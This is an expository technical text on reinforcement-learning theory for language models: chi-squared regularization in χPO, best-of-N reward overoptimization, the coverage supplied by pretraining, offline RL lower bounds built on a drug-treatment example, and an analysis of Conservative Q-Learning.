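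Moving probability to unseen answers is sometimes correct. Suppose three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the reward is linear in these features, and the data contain only the first two. If people prefer the second to the first, the third must be better still, and DPO can correctly make it more likely while making both recorded answers less likely. Practitioners have seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, but this pattern alone doesn't show whether the model has extrapolated well or badly.

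### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Fresh samples enforce the KL penalty, but a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage. Suppose the reference model writes a certain answer once in a million times and a new model writes it half the time. Averaged over the new model's answers, the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's is 250,000, but the KL divergence is only about 6.2 because it averages the logarithm of that ratio.

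The average ratio is the quantity that limits the damage. By the same change of distribution as in the section on concentrability, the reward model's average error on the new model's answers is at most

$$\sqrt{C^\pi\cdot\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the reward model overrates that one answer by 1 and is right about everything else, then ε² is one in a million, and the error would be very hard to notice in the data. The new model's predicted reward is still 0.5 too high, exactly as the formula gives. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.31, so the false gain of 0.5 exceeds it.

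In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) penalize the ratio of the trained policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's, averaged over the trained policy's answers. This average is the *chi-squared divergence* up to a constant. For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by as much as e^{R/β}. Under their penalty, the limit is of order 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the two limits are about 485 million and 21.

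One of their examples has four possible answers. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 comparisons. There is about a 14% chance that neither of the two rare answers appears in any of them, in which case the data can't show which one is good, and the reward model may get them the wrong way round. With β = 0.05, the two penalties then give:

| Answer | Reference model | True reward | Estimated reward | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
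|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | over 99% |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | **96%** | 0.5% |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Training with the KL penalty lowers the average true reward from 0.25 to 0.02, while the chi-squared penalty raises it to almost 0.5. A KL penalty about three times as strong would also raise it, to 0.47, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no strength of KL penalty works.

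Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. With a suitable β, the number of comparisons needed to compete with any given policy is proportional to that policy's average ratio. This is the single-policy guarantee from the section on pessimism, obtained without a separate confidence interval for every answer. However, the best β depends on the unknown coverage, and the guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The guarantee also assumes that a single hidden reward explains people's choices. If preferences can be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, covering one best policy is no longer enough, for much the same reason as in two-player games.

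In the experiments, a one-billion-parameter model wrote summaries, and GPT-4o compared them with a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference between χPO and DPO there is within the noise. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training continues for too long, so it mainly protects against badly chosen settings.

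### Choosing the best of N answers

A simpler way to use a reward model, *best-of-N*, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. More draws raise the chance of including a good answer, but also of including an overrated one. If the reward model gives its highest score to a bad answer that the language model writes once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-N returns that answer 1% of the time with 10 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000.

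Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that for rewards between 0 and 1 the loss compared with a target policy is at most of order

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out a logarithm, where C is the target's average ratio and ε² is again the reward model's mean squared error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best choice is about 100 draws, and each term is then 0.1. At 10,000 draws the second term reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A matching lower bound shows that the harm from large N is real in the worst case.

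No method can guarantee a loss below the order of √(Cε²), which is about 0.03 in this example. The paper's alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, reaches that level by accepting answers at random, with probabilities that rise with the score but are capped by a chi-squared penalty. It needs somewhat more draws, about 300 here, but its guarantee doesn't weaken with further draws.

The researchers tested both methods with 8,192 draws per question. On grade-school mathematics, with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, both raised it by 12 to 13%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the pessimistic method had an advantage because its penalty was tuned while N stayed fixed. A possible theoretical reason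 for the small gaps is that when answers are either right or wrong, the largest and average ratios of the best policy are equal, and best-of-N is close to optimal if N is well chosen.

### What the base model must already contain

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the model writes. Reinforcement learning with a reliable grader, such as a program that checks proofs, might be expected to overcome this limit. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of answers the grader must assess in such training from the number the model must generate.

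They study models that are linear in d features, with a KL penalty of strength β. An earlier algorithm needs only about d²/ε² graded answers to come within ε of the best policy, however poor the *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning) is. But nobody knows how to run that algorithm efficiently. The new theorem shows that, for d large enough, any algorithm that finds answers by sampling from such models must either have a sizeable fraction of all possible answers graded or generate at least on the order of

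$$\min\big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

answers, where C_cov is the largest ratio between the best policy and the base model, and rewards have a range of 1. The proof hides one good answer that the base model rarely writes. The learner can keep sampling until that answer turns up, or it can try parameter settings blindly, which takes exponentially many attempts in d.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, matches this dependence on coverage while keeping the number of graded answers small. It draws many answers from the base model but sends a pair to the grader only if the pair's features differ enough from those already graded. With ten features and β = ε = 0.1, it needs about 10,000 graded answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. If C_cov is 1,000, it also needs about ten trillion generated answers, which is impractical even though the algorithm is efficient in the sense of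 being polynomial.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a method closer to practice, also using a linear model, with one correct answer per prompt. If the base model writes that answer with probability α, the number of graded answers needed grows like 1/α. When the base model does no better than chance on a prompt, the number can be exponential in the length of the answer. Grading every token instead of only the final answer removes the exponential growth, as immediately visible failures did in the ten-stage treatment.

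An experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular string. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned to do so after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. At these rates, a batch of 64 answers would contain no successes 10% of the time for Qwen2-7B and 73% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B. The models also differ in other ways, but the researchers raised and lowered the starting probability through prior training, and this again strongly affected success.

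Reinforcement learning can also narrow coverage. In the idealized model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training keeps certain solution strategies and discards the rest. Suppose the strategies it keeps made up 10% of the base model's attempts, and a strategy that solves a new problem made up 2%. If training keeps that strategy, the success rate per attempt rises from 2% to 20%. If training discards it, the trained model never succeeds, while the base model would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

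*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) proposes a different way past the limits of the base model, by changing what counts as the state. If two texts leave the same problem to solve, treating them as one state merges branches of the tree, as in the two-drug example. The merged state must contain everything relevant to what follows.

### How pretraining produces coverage

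If later training depends so heavily on the base model, it matters how that model acquires its coverage. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure the result by the *coverage profile*,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

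where π_D is the distribution of the training text and π̂ is the trained model. It is the share of the text that the model makes at least N times too rare. They prove that best-of-N succeeds, up to constant factors in N, exactly when this share is small for the answers one wants.

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining, equals the KL divergence from the text to the model plus a constant, and it can greatly understate coverage. At a divergence of 0.01 per token, a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 5. The general inequality relating KL divergence to coverage then guarantees that the model covers 90% of answers only when N is at least about 10²².

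An example with two possible answers shows how coverage can be much better than the KL divergence suggests. Suppose one answer makes up 0.1% of the text and the training data contain 500 examples. This answer has a 61% chance of never appearing in the training data. If it never appears, the fitted model gives it probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite, but the model leaves only 0.1% of the text uncovered. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models with few features, the uncovered share falls roughly like the number of features divided by the number of examples and depends on the length of the answers only through logarithms.

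Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to answer length, while the coverage profile did not. During training, coverage sometimes got worse even as the KL divergence kept improving, so the version with the best KL divergence was not the best for best-of-N. Choosing a version by its coverage is difficult because the true distribution of the text is unknown, so they compare candidate models in a tournament.

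Pretraining can give a model only the coverage that the pretraining text has. If one in ten answers in that text is correct, a 1% coverage failure can become a loss of up to 10% on the task.

### From sampled text to real actions

Sampling text for a grader is usually harmless. If a proof checker rejects 999 proofs and accepts one, the failures have only used computing time, so a model can explore far more freely than a doctor can with patients. A deployed model can still cause harm if a user follows an answer that the reward model overrated. The results on chi-squared penalties and best-of-N directly address this danger.

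Foster and colleagues list known, deterministic transitions among the special features of language models, which allow the theory to treat a whole answer as one action. When the model's output is a command that runs on a real system, such as a file system, or an email that a person replies to, the transitions no longer have this property. The next state depends on things the model didn't write, so the difficulties described in the earlier sections return. Huang and colleagues leave the extension of their method to general Markov decision processes as future work.

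For an agent, drawing a sample can also mean running commands. If an agent finds the right sequence of commands once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-N has to run about 1,000 sequences to identify it by its results. If 1% of attempts delete something important, about ten deletions will occur before the first success. An agent could draft many sequences and run only a few, much as SpannerSampling generates many answers and has few graded. But the theorem for SpannerSampling limits only the number of trials and does not account for how much damage each one does.

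## 2026: knowing the value function without knowing which policy is safe

The table of workable combinations in the section on extra assumptions left out one case. In this case, the candidate set contains the best policy's value function, Q\*, and is complete for the look-ahead that assumes the best next action, while the data cover the best policy but perhaps no other. These assumptions suit Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used offline method. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that learning can be impossible under them. Learning is possible if the data cover all policies, or if the candidates include every policy's value function and look-aheads.

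They construct a family of environments with S states and only four candidate functions. In every environment, the candidate set contains Q\* and is complete, and the best policy's concentrability coefficient is at most 2. The value gap Δ, the smallest advantage of the best action over the next best in any state, can be set anywhere from 0 to ¼. To come within ε of the best policy on average, for ε up to ¼, any learner needs at least on the order of

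$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\min\Big\{\sqrt{S},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records. If the gap is zero, the bound grows with the number of states without limit.

### Two drugs with nearly equal benefits

The construction resembles a treatment in three stages. A doctor first gives drug U or drug V. The patient then shows one of a huge number of detailed profiles. Half of the profiles lead to condition A and half to condition B, and nothing in a profile indicates which. One drug produces only profiles that lead to A, and the other only profiles that lead to B. The drug that leads to A has an immediate benefit of 1 with probability ½, and the drug that leads to B has the same benefit with probability ½ + Δ.

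Finally, the doctor chooses a follow-up drug, X, Y or Z. Either X or Y is dangerous:

| Final condition | Z | X, if Y is dangerous | Y, if Y is dangerous | X, if X is dangerous | Y, if X is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A doctor who knew all this could earn 1 in either condition, so Q\* assigns the value 1 to every profile. The drug that leads to B is worth 1.5 + Δ, and the other 1.5. The best policy gives the drug that leads to B and then gives Z.

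In the log, doctors gave U and V equally often and always followed up with Z. This covers the best policy well, but there are no records of X or Y. In condition A, guessing between X and Y earns −0.5 on average, so a learner should use Z there too, which earns 0. With Z as the only safe follow-up, the right first drug earns 1.5 + Δ and the wrong one earns 0.5, a difference of 1 + Δ. Under Q\*, the difference is only Δ because Q\* assumes perfect later decisions, which this learner can't make.

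The learner therefore has to find out which drug leads to B, and it can use the log to do this in two ways. It can compare the immediate benefits of U and V, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Or it can look for a profile that appears both in a record of the first decision and in a record of what that profile led to. Because the records are separate transitions, such a match occurs only by chance, and finding one takes on the order of √S records.

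With a gap of 0.01 and 100 million profiles, both numbers are 10,000. By a rough calculation, a learner with 1,000 records of each stage picks the right drug about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and loses an average of 0.38 out of an achievable 1.51. With 10,000 records of each stage, it picks the right drug about 94% of the time. The constants in the proof are much weaker and guarantee an average loss above ¼ only up to about 150 records per stage. The factor 1/ε arises because only a fraction 4ε of patients enter this problem. The rest have no decision to make, so most of the log is irrelevant.

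In simpler problems, a learner that can't distinguish two treatments whose values differ by 0.01 loses at most 0.01 by picking the wrong one, but here it loses 1.01. If the data covered all policies, they would include records of X and Y, so the learner would know which one works in condition A. A wrong first choice would then lose only 0.01 again.

### Why completeness doesn't help

In Foster and colleagues' operation example, looking one step ahead with a wrong candidate revealed the hidden subset, so completeness would have made that problem easy. The new example avoids this. Under every candidate, in each of conditions A and B, some follow-up drug earns 1. The look-ahead takes the maximum over follow-up drugs, so it gives 1 for every profile, whichever condition the profile leads to. One stage earlier, it gives the immediate benefit plus 1, which is also in the candidate set.

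*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that completeness can rarely be verified in advance and recommends checking Bellman errors on the data instead. In this example, that check would not reveal a problem, because all four candidates have zero error at the last two stages and at most 0.01 at the first.

The result depends on the candidate set having no further structure. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Golowich and Moitra that the same three assumptions are enough when the candidates are all linear functions of known features, and Che presents a polynomial-time algorithm for linear features. The drug example shows what linearity adds. If we average two candidates that disagree only about X and Y, then X and Y each get a value of −0.5 in condition A and −1 in condition B, so Z is the best follow-up in both, worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The look-ahead of this average is 0 for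 the profiles that lead to A and 1 for the others. A linear set contains all such averages, so if it is also complete, it must contain a function that separates the two groups of profiles.

Complete episodes would solve the example as it stands, because a single patient's full record shows which condition a first drug leads to. Liu and colleagues restore the difficulty with the device of Jia and colleagues, extra steps at which the doctor can move the patient to a random profile. The random move costs 2 points, so the best policy never makes it, but the doctors in the log make it half the time. With H = 24 steps in total, only about one episode in a million avoids every random move and preserves the link between the first drug and the final condition. The best policy's coefficient is still at most 4, and the number of episodes required is at least of order

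$$\frac{1}{\epsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\,\min\Big\{2^H,\ \sqrt{S},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\},$$

where poly(H) is some fixed power of the horizon.

### Estimating values and choosing a policy

In the drug example, estimating Q\* is the easy part. Every candidate gives the best policy the same value, 1.51, so the learner knows the best achievable value but can't find a policy that achieves it. Something similar holds in general when density ratios are available. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* showed that a learner can estimate the best achievable value without a value gap. It assumed a gap only for finding a policy that achieves that value.

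Liu and colleagues treat narrowing down the value function and choosing a policy as separate problems. The learner first uses the data to rule out some candidate value functions, leaving a set ℱ of plausible ones. It then has to choose a policy that does well whichever of them is correct.

Q\* methods usually take the surviving function with the lowest predicted value at the start and follow its greedy policy, which can be a poor choice. Suppose one surviving function assigns a value of 1 to an old treatment and 0 to a new one, while another assigns them 0.49 and 0.51. The second function's maximum, 0.51, is lower than the first's, so this approach selects the second function and gives the new treatment. If the first function is correct, the new treatment is worth 1 less than the old one. Choosing the treatment with the highest worst-case value would instead select the old one, which is at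 most 0.02 worse than the new one.

Methods based on Q\* have used the worse rule because a candidate for Q\* predicts the best policy's value but doesn't generally predict the value of any other policy. Liu and colleagues get around this by considering every environment M whose optimal value function is in ℱ, where any policy has a definite value.

They then set up a game. The learner picks a policy, possibly at random from a distribution ρ, and an opponent picks an environment M in which that policy does badly compared with M's own best policy, π_M. The opponent pays a penalty if M conflicts with the surviving functions. The value of the game is the *offline robust decision-estimation coefficient*:

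$$\mathrm{Ordec}_\eta=\min_{\rho}\,\max_{M}\Big\{J_M(\pi_M)-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[J_M(\pi)]-\eta\,\max_{f\in\mathcal F}D^{\pi_M}(f,M)\Big\}.$$

Here J_M(π) is the value of π in environment M, and η sets the size of the penalty. D is the discrepancy between f and M. It equals the average Bellman error of f in M along the path of π_M, summed over the steps and then squared.

The coefficient measures error along the path of M's best policy. Data that cover the best policy in the real environment rule out any function with a large error along that policy's path. So if a surviving function has a large error along the path of M's best policy, either M is not the real environment or the data don't cover that policy. In both cases, the learner can worry less about M. Similar coefficients for interactive learning measure error along the learner's own path, because an interactive learner can collect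 data there.

Let M\* be the real environment. The opponent could have picked it, so the learner's loss in M\*, minus the penalty for M\*, is at most the value of the game. Moving the penalty to the other side gives

$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb E[J(\hat\pi)]\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Ordec}_\eta}_{\text{decision}}+\underbrace{\eta\,\max_{f\in\mathcal F}D^{\pi^*}(f,M^*)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

In the drug example with all four candidates remaining, the largest discrepancy is Δ², or 0.0001. But every policy loses at least 0.505 in some environment. With η = 100, the estimation term is therefore 0.01 and the decision term is at least 0.495.

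### What keeps each part small

Three conditions limit the decision term. With a value gap of Δ, it is at most

$$\frac{H^2}{2\eta\Delta^2}+\eta\,\max_{f\in\mathcal F}D^{\pi^*}(f,M^*).$$

The new method does not require the gap as an input. The 2022 algorithm did, so when the gap was unknown, it started with the largest possible value, learned a policy, tested it in the real environment, and halved the guess until the policy came close to the estimated best value. On a hospital ward, each test would involve patients. The new method avoids these tests but may need far more data. Suppose the gap is 0.01, the coefficient is 2 and the allowed loss is 0.1. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the horizon, tuning η to a known gap requires about 2 million records, while setting η to the square root of the number of records requires about 10 billion.

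For continuous doses, which usually have no gap, Liu and colleagues show that *curvature* can play the same role when Q\* is linear in known features. Moving a distance t from the best action in feature space must lower the value by at least κt^β, for some κ > 0 and β ≥ 1. For example, suppose each treatment is a point on a circle of radius 1, and its value is its coordinate in the direction of the best point. The loss at distance t from the best point is then t²/2, so β = 2. If the estimation error is also inversely proportional to the number of records n, the guaranteed loss falls like n^(−1/4), and halving that loss takes 16 times as much data. The theorem also requires that similar actions have similar values under every policy.

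The remaining condition changes the objective by subtracting a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as in the training of language models. Suppose the reference policy in the drug example almost never uses X or Y. With a strong enough penalty, condition A is worth about 0 instead of 1, and the new Q\* differs between the two groups of profiles, so any candidate set that contains it also separates them. With a KL penalty of strength α, the number of records needed grows like 1/ε², whereas a 2023 analysis by Uehara and colleagues gave 1/ε⁴. Part of this improvement comes from including the penalty in the objective when measuring success. For the reward alone, Liu and colleagues' bound still corresponds to 1/ε⁴.

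The estimation term has its own three conditions. Under completeness, it is of order C/n, up to logarithms and factors of the horizon, where C is the best policy's coefficient. It also falls like 1/n given a set of functions that contains the best policy's density ratio.

The last is *low Bellman rank*, a standard condition in interactive learning. Under this condition, the average Bellman error of any function under any policy is the inner product of two low-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. Offline learning also needs a log in which each entry contains two independent records from the same policy, such as two patients of the same doctor. Multiplying the two records' Bellman errors and averaging over entries then estimates the squared average error without bias, much as two independent next states do in a simulator. The log must also cover the best policy's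 vector. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping either requirement can make the number of records needed exponential in the horizon, even with a large value gap.

Any condition for the decision can go with any condition for the estimate, which makes nine combinations, only two of which were known before. Nobody has shown that the coefficient is a lower bound on the loss as well as an upper bound, and solving the game exactly is computationally hard.

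### Conservative Q-Learning

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method that keeps value estimates low without calculating a confidence interval for each action. In the form that Liu and colleagues analyse, it chooses the candidate f that minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{a'}f(s,a')-f(s,a)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(f(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal T}f(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

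where the averages run over the log and 𝒯̂f is the look-ahead estimated by regression. (The analysis uses a softened maximum that includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy.) The first term is the amount by which f prefers its own favourite action to the recorded one. The second penalizes Bellman errors, and λ sets its weight.

The first term produces pessimism about the policy's value, though this isn't obvious. If the log consists of real episodes and the Bellman errors are close to zero, the predictions telescope along each episode, so the predicted value at the start equals the average return in the log plus the sum of the preferences over all steps. For example, if the average return in the log is 6 and f's preference for its own action is 0.2 at each of ten steps, f predicts 8 at the start. Reducing the preferences lowers that prediction, so the method roughly follows the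 usual rule of picking the plausible function with the lowest starting value.

The 2020 paper proved that the estimates lie below the policy's true value if the policy changes slowly during training. That doesn't say how much data it takes to find a good policy, and according to Liu and colleagues, earlier analyses of that question covered only environments small enough for a table. They prove that with a realizable and complete candidate set, data from real episodes and a KL penalty of strength α, the loss is at most of order

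$$\frac{H^5}{\alpha^2}\Big(\frac{C}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda H L}{n}\Big),$$

where L = log(|ℱ||𝒢|/δ), ℱ is now the full candidate set and 𝒢 is the set used for the regression. If λ grows like √n, the loss falls like 1/√n, and it depends on coverage of the best policy only. With ten steps, α = 0.1, C = 2 and 1,000 functions in each set, a loss of 1 on a scale of 0 to 10 takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ records, ignoring constants. The theorem identifies conditions under which the method works, but it can't explain good results on ordinary datasets. The penalty is also essential to it. Without one, the drug example satisfies all the other assumptions, and no method can learn reliably from too few records.

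### Competing with any covered policy

More is known when the candidates include the value function of every policy under consideration, not just Q\*. If completeness also holds for every policy, the version-space method of Xie and colleagues does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, whether or not that policy is optimal.

With Q\* alone, a learner cannot achieve this stronger guarantee, even when the value gap is large. Change the drug example so that U always gives an immediate benefit with probability 0.6 and V with probability 0.5. A few hundred records are enough to establish these probabilities, but the learner can no longer tell from the benefits which drug leads to condition B. If V does, the policy "V, then Z" earns 1.5 and the log covers it well. The best policy is then U followed by the right choice between X and Y, which earns 1.6, but the log has no record of X or Y after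 U. A learner that chooses U for its higher benefit and then Z for safety earns only 0.6.

Adding every policy's value function removes the difficulty because one of those policies always uses Z, and its value function is 0 for the profiles that lead to A and 1 for the others. As in the operation example, a candidate set for the whole family would need such a function for every possible way of splitting the profiles, which is far too many for a useful guarantee. The stronger assumption is therefore reasonable only if someone already has a good idea of which features of a profile matter.

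Che suspects that if the candidates include every policy's value function, full episodes could make up for the lack of completeness even when the data cover only one policy. This question is still open. The example with extra steps doesn't settle it because its four candidates don't include the value function for always using Z.
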